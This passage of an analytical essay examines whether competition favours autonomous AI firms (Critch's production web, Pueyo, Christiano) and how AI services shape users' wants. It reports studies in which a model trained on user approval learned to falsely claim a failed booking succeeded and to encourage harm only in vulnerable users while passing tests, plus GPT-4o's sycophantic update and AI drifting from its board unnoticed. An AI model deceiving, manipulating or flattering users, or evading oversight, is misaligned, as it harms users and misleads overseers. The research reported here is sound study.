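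Sytsma's model doesn't show that an economy has to remove its last human researchers to get most of the gains. Agent World does gain by far the most in runs where AI makes up over 90 per cent of researchers, and little where it makes up less than a quarter. But the model treats agents and people as perfect substitutes, so a few remaining human researchers don't slow the others down. In the high-growth runs, agents are cheap and numerous, which explains both the fast growth and AI's large share of research.

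Removing human oversight also does little to speed up production unless oversight is the slowest step. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, which is a task that must either expand without limit or become infinitely valuable at the margin for output to grow without limit. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If the furniture firm has to wait months for its oak to dry, a manager who takes two days to approve the order adds very little delay.

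## When competition favours autonomous AI and when it does not

Slow-drying oak protects the manager's role at the furniture firm only while rival firms also have to wait for their wood to dry. If one of them buys a fast kiln and lets software approve its orders, the others have to decide whether they can keep taking two days to approve an order. For the services picture to hold, suppliers that keep their AI bounded have to survive this kind of competition. They won't if the market selects for autonomy, meaning that firms which give AI more independence grow at the expense of firms which give it less.

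### What selection for autonomy requires

A market selects for autonomy only if firms differ in how much they leave to AI and those differences last. Leaving more to AI must also make a firm grow faster, and the faster-growing firms must displace the slower ones rather than coexist with them.

A simple equation turns growth rates into market shares. If firm *i* has the share *sᵢ* and grows at the rate *gᵢ*, its share changes each year by about

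*sᵢ* × (*gᵢ* − *ḡ*)

where *ḡ* is the average growth rate of the market, with larger firms counting for more. Suppose three furniture makers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market and grow by 2, 4 and 10 per cent a year. The average is 4.2 per cent. In one year the first firm loses about 1.1 percentage points of the market, the second loses 0.06 and the third gains 1.16. The second firm loses share even though it is growing, and it will lose more each year as the third firm pulls up the average.

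Only differences between firms matter in this equation, so a tax or a safety check that slows every firm equally does not change their shares.

The size of the advantage determines how long selection takes. If autonomous firms start with 1 per cent of a market and grow one percentage point faster than bounded ones, they need about 460 years to reach half of it. With an advantage of four points they need 115 years, and with twenty points 23 years. (Sytsma's 3.8-point growth gap can't be used here, because most of it comes from automation, not autonomy.)

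Copying can spread autonomy much faster than selection does. Suppose autonomous and bounded firms each have half the market, and the bounded ones copy their rivals after two years. By then, a four-point advantage would have raised the original autonomous firms' share only to 52 per cent, but copying would have made every firm autonomous. Managers who copy because they fear selection may therefore do more to spread autonomy than selection itself.

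A firm can also lose market share without going out of business. The slowest of the three furniture makers still produces more tables every year, and its customers might notice nothing unless the faster firms bid up the price of oak or sawmills stopped dealing with anyone who takes two days to answer.

Competition can favour AI systems that depend on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of AI systems that rely on people to restore them but can also invest in restoring themselves, at the expense of alignment with people. Aligned systems grow faster unless the productivity of that investment exceeds a threshold. Above the threshold, the fastest-growing systems invest only in restoring themselves and drop alignment altogether. The threshold is proportional to the human help available to each system. If the number of AI systems grew tenfold and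 the total human help stayed the same, the threshold would fall by 90%, even if no system had become better at restoring itself.

### The production web

Critch's production web is the best-known story of how such competition could end badly. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes four versions of it. In the first, technology companies develop an assistant that analyses a firm's cash flows and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff. Firms that delay adopting it begin to fall behind, so they follow, and the assistant replaces even some chief executives.

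The most automated companies negotiate faster than anyone else, and they start trading with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. New manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join the group. One company in the group then develops an assistant that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years the group has retired nearly all its human workers on generous terms and needs nothing from outside companies.

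At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies have stopped using human banks, which were too slow for them, and their digital currencies leave auditors no paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts are little help, because competition law depends on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

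In the second version, the engineers are automated first, and their software then takes over management. In the third, some banks automate and keep pace with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the spending is for. But a few countries relax their rules to attract the companies, those countries' economies boom, and the stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

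The fourth version doesn't need existing firms to change. A company promotes its digital currency by giving away software for automated bargaining. Within 60 days, dozens of organisations without human managers are using it to broker deals for a commission. By the end of the first year, these organisations are building 100,000 free houses a day, which makes them popular, and in the second year they build factories that build more factories.

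Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. Similarly, if one of a group of friends walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up. It also makes little difference who walks in front.

The versions make it plausible that the order of automation doesn't matter. A law that protected managers but not engineers would change the order but probably not the outcome. In the first three versions, autonomy spreads mostly through firms copying each other, while in the fourth it spreads mostly through new firms entering the market.

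These stories are limited evidence of robustness, though, because Critch wrote all four endings and kept the competitive pressure that drives them the same in each. One reader of the post objected that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change in the stories, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. Critch also cites policy research from 2020 that found precedents for races to the top and expected competition to work differently across industries. If it does, the story might describe haulage well but not nursing.

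### The firm that pays people nothing

The production web gives automated firms an advantage in speed. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, finds a second advantage in what a firm does with its money. Firms grow largely out of the earnings they retain, so he expects competition to favour whichever firms retain most. With single numbers in place of his lists of inputs, the retained earnings of all firms together are

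*RE* = *F*(*R*, *L*, *K*; *E*) − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

| Term | Meaning | What competition does to it in Pueyo's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Output from natural resources *R*, labour *L* and capital *K* (including intelligent machines), given the state of the environment *E* | Raises it, until energy and the environment set a limit |
| *wL* | Wages | Pushes them down to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper |
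| *iK* | Dividends and interest paid to households | Pushes them to nothing |
| *δK* | Depreciation of capital | Lowers it, except where assets quickly become outdated |
| *g* | Taxes, minus what governments pay to firms | Leaves whatever governments can negotiate |

Payments between firms don't appear, because one firm's dividend is another firm's income and the two cancel out.

Suppose a firm has capital of 300 and produces 100 a year. It pays 50 in wages, 10 to its human investors and 10 in taxes, and spends 15 replacing worn-out machines. It keeps the remaining 15, so its capital grows by 5 per cent. If it could produce the same output without paying people or the government anything, it would keep 85 and its capital would grow by 28 per cent.

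To keep more money for expansion, a firm would have to cut wages, payments to owners and the taxes that fund state transfers. These payments give households money to spend, and every unit that reaches a household is one the firm can't use to expand.

Pueyo therefore thinks that firms paying profits to households "would probably be outcompeted" by firms that other firms own or that nobody effectively owns. If two firms each start with capital of 100 and earn 10 per cent on it, one that reinvests everything grows by 10 per cent a year, while one that pays 40 per cent of its profit to households grows by 6 per cent.

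| Year | Capital of the firm that pays households | Its payout that year | Capital of the firm that pays nothing | Share of combined capital held by the firm that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 179 | 7 | 259 | 59% |
| 25 | 429 | 17 | 1,083 | 72% |
| 50 | 1,842 | 74 | 11,739 | 86% |

After 50 years, the firm that pays out nothing holds about 86 per cent of the combined capital, and payouts have fallen from 20 per cent of the two firms' profits to about 5 per cent. But households receive 18 times as much as they did at the start, so this would be relative decoupling. Few households would complain unless the larger firm had made land or food unaffordable.

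The example assumes that both firms keep earning 10 per cent even after their combined capital has grown 68-fold. If returns fell as capital grew, the gap between the firms would widen more slowly. The example also doesn't explain why anyone would fund a firm that never pays its investors. Investors expect a return, so a firm without real owners would need an unusual founder, or would have to buy out its shareholders once it was rich.

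Pueyo presents this as a thought experiment. He removes political constraints by assuming governments that exist mainly to serve markets, and technical constraints by assuming almost unlimited technology. Under those assumptions, demand would consist mostly of firms buying equipment from other firms, and this demand "would serve no purpose". He is not sure that growth by each firm would add up to growth of the whole economy.

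He compares people who live off such firms to parasites, which depend on organisms that surpass them. Parasites survive by reproducing faster than they die, and he sees no equivalent for shareholders. But pensioners and landlords have lived off other people's production for centuries because the law enforces their claims. His comparison is apt only if firms can escape or change the law.

### Would an automated firm desert its owners?

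The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more basic objection in the comments below Critch's post. He asked what an automated firm would do differently if its AI were aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it tried to do what they wanted. Such a firm would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and invest nearly all it earned. But heavy investment doesn't determine what people eventually do with the proceeds. If food ran short, an aligned chief executive should work as hard to secure food as it had to secure steel. Christiano asked at which step this firm would act against its owners.

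In Critch's answer, the AI and its board at first meet regularly so that the board can correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meetings. The AI warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes difficult.

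In his view, each AI could remain well aligned by ordinary standards while the drift added up. He illustrated the danger of treating "nearly perfect" as "perfect" by noting that 0.9999 to the power of a million is practically zero.

Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment. In his view, if the AI behaves well only when someone checks it every day, the problem is in the AI, and better alignment would fix it. Another commenter wondered whether Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much work a check would take. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, competition is leading Critch's boards to give up an easy check. If it took as much effort as building the system, Christiano's description fits better.

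They also disagreed about how much a firm loses by serving people. Critch expected that organisations that sought only to acquire more resources would tend to beat those with other goals, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano thought the resource-seeking organisations would win, but very slowly. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99 per cent of their income and he saved 95 per cent, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The share equation gives a fall of only about a third (10,000^(−4/99) ≈ 0.69), which supports his case.

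The result looks much milder than the payout example because the saving rates are closer together. People consume 5 per cent of their income in Christiano's example and 40 per cent in the payout example. His reply works well in a very rich economy, where a tiny share of income would feed everyone, but less well in the decades before that, when people still need a large share of their income.

Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when firms or business cultures that care only about expansion might pull ahead and everyone who wanted influence would copy or invest in them. Christiano asked what would put them ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can invest just as hard. Critch suggested that the production-minded parts of rival countries would cooperate unusually well with each other. Christiano couldn't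 see why, because an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose to one that sold it, and they didn't settle the point.

Christiano is more convincing about investment, because a firm can grow quickly and still serve its owners by paying them later. Critch's argument is stronger where opportunities disappear before a board can meet, but his scenario depends on how much growth a firm would lose by waiting for board decisions, which he doesn't estimate.

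Commercial pressure also might not make AI as well aligned as Christiano's reply requires, because he expected customers to be reasonably happy with systems that perform well in audits and only appear to do a good job. Even an AI that served its shareholders perfectly would not help people if those shareholders were other firms in a ring of cross-ownership.

### Savers and shoppers

Payouts need not slow the growth of people's capital, because the people who receive them can reinvest them. Suppose households spend half of their payouts from the paying firm and invest the rest in new shares that also earn 10 per cent. If they treat the income from those shares in the same way, their capital grows by 8 per cent a year instead of 6. After 50 years they hold 29 per cent of the combined capital instead of 14. If they spend only a tenth of their payouts, they hold 45 per cent. Households fall behind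 to the extent that they consume, even though consumption is what the economy is supposed to be for.

Households may also earn less on what they save. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that larger funds did better. He attributes this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and choose from more investments. A household that earned 8 per cent and saved it all would fall behind a firm that earned 10 per cent and reinvested it all, just as fast as a household that earned 10 per cent and spent a fifth of that return. AI might narrow the gap in returns by giving small savers good advice cheaply, or widen it if the best opportunities are open only to large investors.

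Firms also compete to please the people who buy from them. If competition pushes a furniture maker to switch from tables to racking, another firm can profit by making tables for the households it leaves behind. As long as those households have money to spend, this is a strong reply to the fear that markets abandon people, and it explains why a single firm's drift away from them proves little.

Competition can undermine that too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate jobs and so reduce what workers can spend. Suppose ten firms share a local market equally. One of them replaces a worker who cost $50,000 a year with AI that costs $30,000, and the worker then spends $40,000 less at the ten firms. The firm saves $20,000 and loses $4,000 in sales, but the ten firms together lose $40,000. In the model, firms automate more than is best for them as a group, even though each can see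 exactly how automation reduces spending.

The lost spending may return if the firm's owners or the government spend the extra money at the same shops. Otherwise, firms could still compete for human customers while reducing the number of people able to pay.

### What tips a market one way or the other

A small cost saving matters more when profit margins are thin. Suppose autonomy cuts the cost of making a $100 table by $2. If tables cost $98 to make, profit doubles from $2 to $4, and the autonomous firm can grow twice as fast. If it lowers its price to $97, the bounded firm must match it and lose a dollar on every table. If tables cost $70 to make, the same saving raises profit by only about 7 per cent, from $30 to $32, and the bounded firm can match price cuts down to $70 without losing money. Competition therefore strongly favours autonomy when margins are thin, while a firm with ample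 margins can keep its manager, though it also has money to experiment with.

Free entry also favours autonomous AI at first. A new firm can leave decisions to AI from its first day, while an established firm has existing staff and habits and needs its board to agree to the change. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) argues that businesses built around AI outperform those that people run, and compares an online lender that streamlines its loan decisions with a traditional bank. At a young company called Swan AI, the founders step in only when their AI sales agents stray from the brand's tone or from ethical expectations. These examples don't show that such companies grow faster over many years.

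New firms may also have an advantage that doesn't depend on how well AI makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social contributions, while AI carries few equivalent costs. They also expect investors to prefer AI businesses because these can expand without spending years training new staff. But the entry of new firms also protects people who can pay, because a newcomer can serve households that other firms have dropped.

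Buyers who can judge quality reward firms that check their work. Suppose human checks add $10 to the cost of a table and reduce the chance that it breaks from 4 to 2 per cent. If a broken table costs the household $600, the checks save it $12 on average. A household that can tell the tables apart will therefore pay for the better one, but one that can't will buy the cheaper one, and the careful firm will lose sales.

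Households may soon hand this judgement to AI. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), AI models shopped for staplers, fitness watches and other products, 1,000 times for each category, with the products in a different order each time. The resulting market shares depended on which model was used. Suppliers in such a market compete partly to be chosen by the model. Even buyers who judge products perfectly, however, can discipline only what a firm sells them, not what it does with the profit, and the buyers who judge best may be the automated warehouses that buy racking.

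Costly errors favour bounded services even when autonomous firms grow faster on average. Suppose an autonomous firm grows by 14 per cent in most years, but has a 5 per cent chance each year of making a decision that halves its capital. Its average growth is 10.8 per cent a year, compared with a steady 10 per cent for a bounded firm. But a firm that loses half its capital has to double what is left to recover, so over a long period the typical autonomous firm compounds at only about 9.4 per cent a year.

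The effect on the market depends on whether the disasters happen at the same time. If hundreds of autonomous firms have unrelated bad years, the lucky ones more than make up for the others, and the group grows by 10.8 per cent and gains share. A market could therefore select for autonomy even though most autonomous firms had done badly. If the firms all use the same model and fail in the same year, the group compounds at 9.4 per cent and loses share.

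Speed favours autonomous AI when opportunities vanish quickly, as they do for a firm whose rivals decide immediately. This advantage grows as more firms automate. Once suppliers use AI to sell and customers use AI to buy, a firm with human negotiators slows both down, and they may prefer to deal with someone else. In Critch's story, the automated companies first separate from the rest in this way.

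Open interfaces are shared technical standards that let services from different suppliers work together. They help bounded services compete, because a firm can combine a design service, a purchasing service and a delivery service as easily as it can buy one system that does everything. Without such standards, AI agents from different suppliers might work together poorly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could work better with others of their own type, which would give everyone a reason to choose the most common one. But the standards that let a household's shopping service order from a furniture maker also let a steelmaker and a robot maker trade with nobody else involved. Open interfaces therefore make it less likely that one system takes over all the tasks, but do little to ensure that the chain of requests leads back to people.

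Having only a few model suppliers can keep competition from favouring autonomous AI. If every furniture maker rents the same model with the same settings, the firms don't differ in autonomy, so competition between them can't select for it. The supplier sets the level of autonomy for all of them, which could be good or bad for people depending on what it chooses. Firms can weaken this effect by adapting the model with their own data. *An Economy of AI Agents* also raises the possibility that a supplier could sell agents that keep prices high for all the firms using them, a kind of indirect collusion. Consumers would pay more, but the high margins would relieve the pressure on each firm to give up human control.

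Rivalry between states can lead governments to remove protections that no single firm could escape. A tax that every domestic firm pays doesn't affect their market shares relative to each other, but foreign firms may not pay it. Suppose two countries start with equal capital, earn 10 per cent a year on it and reinvest whatever they don't tax. The first taxes profits at 30 per cent to support its citizens, and the second taxes them at 10 per cent. After 20 years, the second country's capital is about 45 per cent larger than the first's. The first country's government might accept that difference in peacetime, but not if it feared the second country's army.

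Christiano thought that countries with low taxes would gain ground this way even more slowly than thrifty investors do, and that war would redistribute far more wealth. Another commenter argued that a handful of governments hold most of the power in the world economy, can coerce their own companies, and would have every reason to stop a process about to kill everyone, including their leaders. Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. The commenter's argument is persuasive about a danger that everyone can see, but relative decoupling comes with no obvious warning, because people keep getting richer while it happens.

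### Securities trading and medical advice

These conditions combine very differently in trading securities and in giving medical advice.

| Condition | Securities trading | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | Tiny on each fast trade | Often ample, and many patients don't pay the full price themselves |
| Entry | Open to those with enough capital and fast connections | Restricted by licences, except for general information |
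| Judging quality | Investors see their returns but can mistake luck for skill | Patients often can't tell whether advice was good |
| Errors | Mostly cost the fund its own investors' money | Can injure or kill a patient |
| Speed | Can matter within fractions of a second | Usually matters over hours or days, except in emergencies |

Nearly everything in trading favours letting AI act alone. If the chance to profit halves every second, a trader who takes ten seconds to approve a deal has lost 99.9 per cent of its value. Human checks also cost far too much, since even a brief one costs more than the five cents a trade might earn. Funds can still limit total losses, so the bound on resources can remain even when people no longer approve trades.

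By about 2015, automated systems determined between half and two-thirds of US share trading, according to figures that Pueyo cites. He takes this as a sign that human owners are losing their function in the economy, because their useful role was to allocate capital. The figure is good evidence that competition can remove people from fast decisions, but poor evidence that it removes them as owners. The systems decided which investor held a share at a given moment, and that investor still received the dividends. Even in trading, which may be the clearest case of selection for autonomy, a market can automate almost all its decisions and still pay people.

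In medical advice the same pressures are much weaker. If the value of a treatment halves every month, waiting a day for a doctor to confirm it loses about 2 per cent of that value. Suppose the doctor's check costs $40 and catches 80 per cent of serious errors, each of which does $20,000 of harm. By the review rule, the check is worthwhile if more than one in 400 pieces of advice contain such an error. A clinic that is liable for the harm has good reason to pay for the check.

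Once serious errors became rarer than one in 400, a clinic would save money by dropping the check, and its patients might be no worse off. For patients who have no doctor, the alternative to unchecked advice is no advice. But a service that answers one patient's question and then stops is still bounded, even with little or no human supervision, and the request comes directly from someone who wants to get well.

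In medicine, the greater risk comes from the business model. A company that sells advice by subscription might instruct its AI to keep subscribers paying. Patients who can't judge the advice would struggle to tell a service that made them healthier from one that made them worry enough to come back. Competition could then reward the service that made them worry, even if a doctor had approved every answer.

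## When AI services shape the wants they serve

A medical service that worries its subscribers into coming back can meet most of the conditions that keep production tied to people. Each consultation ends, a patient asked for it, and the patient had the money to pay. The service fails only the fifth condition, that suppliers don't create the wants they serve.

### How an answer can lead to the next request

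Suppose a household asks a furnishing service which table would suit its kitchen. The service recommends a good one and adds that the old chairs will look shabby beside it. The household had not minded the chairs before, but a month later it asks the same service about new ones.

The service did a limited task and stopped. It had no plan to sell chairs and may not remember the household. But its developer compares versions of the service and keeps whichever brings more customers back. Suppose 10 per cent of households return within a month when the service only answers the question, and 11 per cent when it also mentions the chairs. No household could detect this difference, but a developer that tried each version on 100,000 households would find it easily, because the gap would be about seven times the standard error, the amount by which chance typically shifts such a comparison. If ten rounds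 of testing each raised the return rate by a tenth of its current level, it would climb from 10 to 26 per cent.

The result is a loop in which the service's answer changes what the household wants, the new want leads to a new request, and the developer rewards the kind of answer that produced it. The selection happens between tasks, when the developer decides which version to train further or release, so the loop doesn't require an autonomous agent. Nor does it require a scheming developer, because services that happened to bring people back would grow faster than the others even if nobody ran any tests.

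An auditor who traced the wood for the new chairs would find a household at the start of the chain. The purchase record would look perfect, but even a signed mandate for the household's shopping agent would show only that someone wanted the chairs, not how they came to want them.

### Galbraith and Hayek on learned wants

Economists argued about this long before AI. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith described a "dependence effect": as a society grows richer, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, because people copy what their neighbours buy and firms advertise. Economists usually justify production by the wants it meets, but Galbraith thought this justification failed if production had created those wants. He gave the example of a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts every morning. Supplying him with shirts would make sense, but if he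 had raised the demons himself, it might be better to reduce their number.

Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people learn from others to want nearly everything they value beyond food, shelter and sex, but denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. Writers, for example, create the demand for literature by writing it, so by Galbraith's reasoning literature would hardly be worth producing. Hayek also denied that any one producer could determine what people want, since each is only one influence among many.

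Hayek is right that a want can matter even if someone else inspired it. The household may get years of pleasure from its new chairs. But his claim about producers depends on how much influence a producer has, and AI could change that. A billboard shows everyone the same message, and a rival can put up another beside it. An assistant talks to each household separately, adapts to its replies, and may give it most of its advice.

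Drawing on Galbraith's later book *The New Industrial State*, Pueyo expects AI to strengthen the influence of firms through targeted advertising and machines that appeal to people's emotions. He cites evidence that advertising makes people work longer hours for lower wages because they want to consume more. He suggests that, at the extreme, people would become addicted to both consumption and work.

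Kulveit and colleagues accept Hayek's starting point, that culture largely determines what people want. They add that harmful ideas and practices used to spread only through people, so the worst tended to die out with the communities they damaged. AI systems could keep an idea in circulation without healthy communities. Societies slowly learned to resist spam email, but AI systems could discover psychological weaknesses faster than societies learn to guard against them. The historical claim is loose, since plenty of harmful customs lasted for centuries. But it suggests that learned wants have been tolerable on the whole because people mostly learned them from other people, who had to live with the results too.

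### Informing, persuading and manipulating

If influence alone doesn't discredit a want, the kind of influence must matter. A furniture seller informs a household by truthfully telling it that oak swells in a damp kitchen. The seller persuades it by arguing openly for oak, with reasons the household can check and reject. The seller manipulates it by relying on a false belief, a hidden motive or a weakness, such as a fear of what guests will think. A practical test is whether the influence would still work if the household understood what the seller was doing and why.

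*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, proposes a related standard. A conversation with AI disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment that misstates her position. Changing someone's behaviour isn't disempowering in itself, nor is losing a skill they no longer need, such as navigating by the stars.

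A tutor can change what a pupil wants and still pass both tests. Suppose the pupil hates algebra in September but asks for harder problems by March. The method would still work if the tutor explained that it began with easy problems to build her confidence. An exam also gives evidence of success that doesn't depend on her opinion of the tutor. If the tutor instead relied on her fear of breaking a 90-day streak, she might practise every evening without learning much more.

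A shopping assistant manipulates a household if a secret commission decides how it ranks chairs, but not if it ranks them by what the household said it cared about. Disclosing the commission should turn the manipulation into persuasion, although experiments give some reason to doubt that it does.

It can be harder to judge whether a companion app serves its user's wants. A lonely man may know how the app works, enjoy it anyway and slowly stop seeing his friends. He would still accept its influence if it were fully disclosed, but a year earlier he might have been horrified by the change. The app also earns more the longer he stays. If 5 per cent of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $200 at $10 a month. If the app were so good at helping people make friends that 20 per cent left each month, it would earn only $50 from each.

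Evidence from general assistants suggests that people form such attachments. Where Sharma and colleagues found moderate or strong attachment to Claude, people most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some were distressed about limits on conversation length. Claude is not a companion app, so these findings don't show how common attachment is among people who subscribe to one.

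### Advice without persuasion

Drexler warns in section 14.7 of his report that advanced AI systems will have enormous scope to "please the people they harm". His examples, already current when he wrote, are addictive games, comfortable filter bubbles and messages that developers optimise for appeal regardless of truth. He counts this among the risks of AI services themselves and thinks the remedies raise questions of values and policy that may be intractable. Drexler therefore never meant the services model to guarantee the fifth condition.

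Section 25 offers a partial remedy, in which developers train an adviser on the value of its advice rather than on whether the client accepts it. A furnishing service trained this way would score well if its chairs suited the households that bought them, even if it sold few.

This removes the reason to exaggerate to win acceptance. But someone still has to measure how well things turned out, and the obvious way is to ask the household. Suppose that after a year the household would rate chair A 7 out of 10 and chair B 5, but the adviser can describe B in a way that changes the household's taste and raises B's rating to 9. An adviser trained only on results would recommend B and describe it that way. The household may have learned to appreciate a better chair, as people learn to appreciate novels, or the adviser may have talked it into liking a worse one. Drexler's rule protects the household's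 choice among options but not the standard by which it later judges the result.

Competition may favour persuasive advisers anyway, and he expects the most appealing advice to often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He expects the main danger to come from people who use AI to deceive on a large scale for profit and power. He thinks effective countermeasures would probably also need AI that can influence large audiences.

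### Wants that change while AI serves them

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what happens when the standard can move. Developers usually train AI to maximise a reward that stands for what a person wants, and they treat those wants as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the reward *R* depend on the person's state of mind θ, which the AI can change. Leaving out the rest of the world, a system that acts for *H* steps then maximises

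*R*(*a*₁; θ₁) + *R*(*a*₂; θ₂) + … + *R*(*a*_H; θ_H)

where *aₜ* is the system's action at step *t*. It can raise the total by choosing actions that suit the person, or by changing the person so that its actions suit them.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, so the first scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, so every later one scores +100. After *n* conspiracy theories the total is 100(*n* − 2), which is positive from the third one onwards. On the first day Bob would want the system not to show him any, but by the third day he would want it to keep showing them indefinitely.

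More generally, if changing someone's wants lowers the system's reward by *C* once and then raises it by *g* at every later step, the change produces a net gain whenever more than *C*/*g* steps remain. Limiting a service's time therefore discourages slow manipulation, because the service finishes before the manipulation can produce a net gain. But Carroll and colleagues show that this protection is incomplete, because a short horizon can encourage quick tricks. A misleading headline wins a click immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that considers only one step benefits from using it. A system with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

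A developer could instead choose more carefully whose judgement the system should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice and find a serious flaw in each. Six of these rules illustrate the range.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making wants easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | The system can change the person in any way that the final version approves of |
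| The person at the start | The system locks in wants that the person would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without AI | The system can't help the person to improve beyond that |
| The person at the next step only | Clickbait still pays |
| Every version of the person that could result | Often the system may do nothing at all |

Satisfying the wants a person starts with can also make him miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one.

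The last rule allows the system to act only if no version of the person would rather have had no AI. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is to leave him alone. The rule might also forbid the algebra tutor, if the pupil in September would rather not have had one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a harmful influence in one story and a welcome one in another. No formula of this kind can distinguish the tutor from the conspiracy channel, so someone has to judge which change is for the better. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people already help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

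### Training on users' approval

A thumbs-up button gives developers a cheap way to find out what people want. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from this kind of feedback. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. Each conversation lasted one or two exchanges.

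In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to falsely claim it had booked the trip, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel at all. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. They approved when it encouraged them, so the model learned to do that.

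Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users responsive to such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Averages hide this kind of behaviour, because a model that harms every vulnerable user and nobody else still behaves well in 98 per cent of conversations.

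Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made the model look better on tests. When another model filtered out conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying but discouraged people from booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers wrote the situations in which bad advice would win approval. The results therefore show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so among real people. They are still strong evidence that manipulation doesn't require a long-term plan, since the model learned it in tasks that ended after a message or two.

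A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update, among other changes, added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

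The update also passed the tests that matter most in a market. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. Within days, the company began to withdraw it. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and describes the episode as a big news story.

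This case supports both sides. A company trained a model partly on users' approval, and the model became worse for them even as they approved, much as one would expect from the simulations. But the company noticed and reversed course, which Hayek might have taken as a sign that producers can't simply decide what people will accept. The flattery was also crude enough for journalists to write about. A change that took two years and affected only a small share of users might not have attracted the same attention. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly users at the time, so even 2 per cent would be 10 million people.

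### What people approve of in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Claude classified the conversations, and its ratings were nearly always within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the person already believed. Severe cases in which people handed moral judgements or important personal decisions over to Claude were even rarer.

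Moderate or severe potential for any of these harms appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. In some conversations the harm had visibly occurred. People who sent romantic messages written by Claude regretted it immediately and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, to find out whether people liked such conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when people had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average when they had visibly come to believe something false. User feedback can therefore correct a service when people notice the harm, but not when they are left with false beliefs they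 don't recognize.

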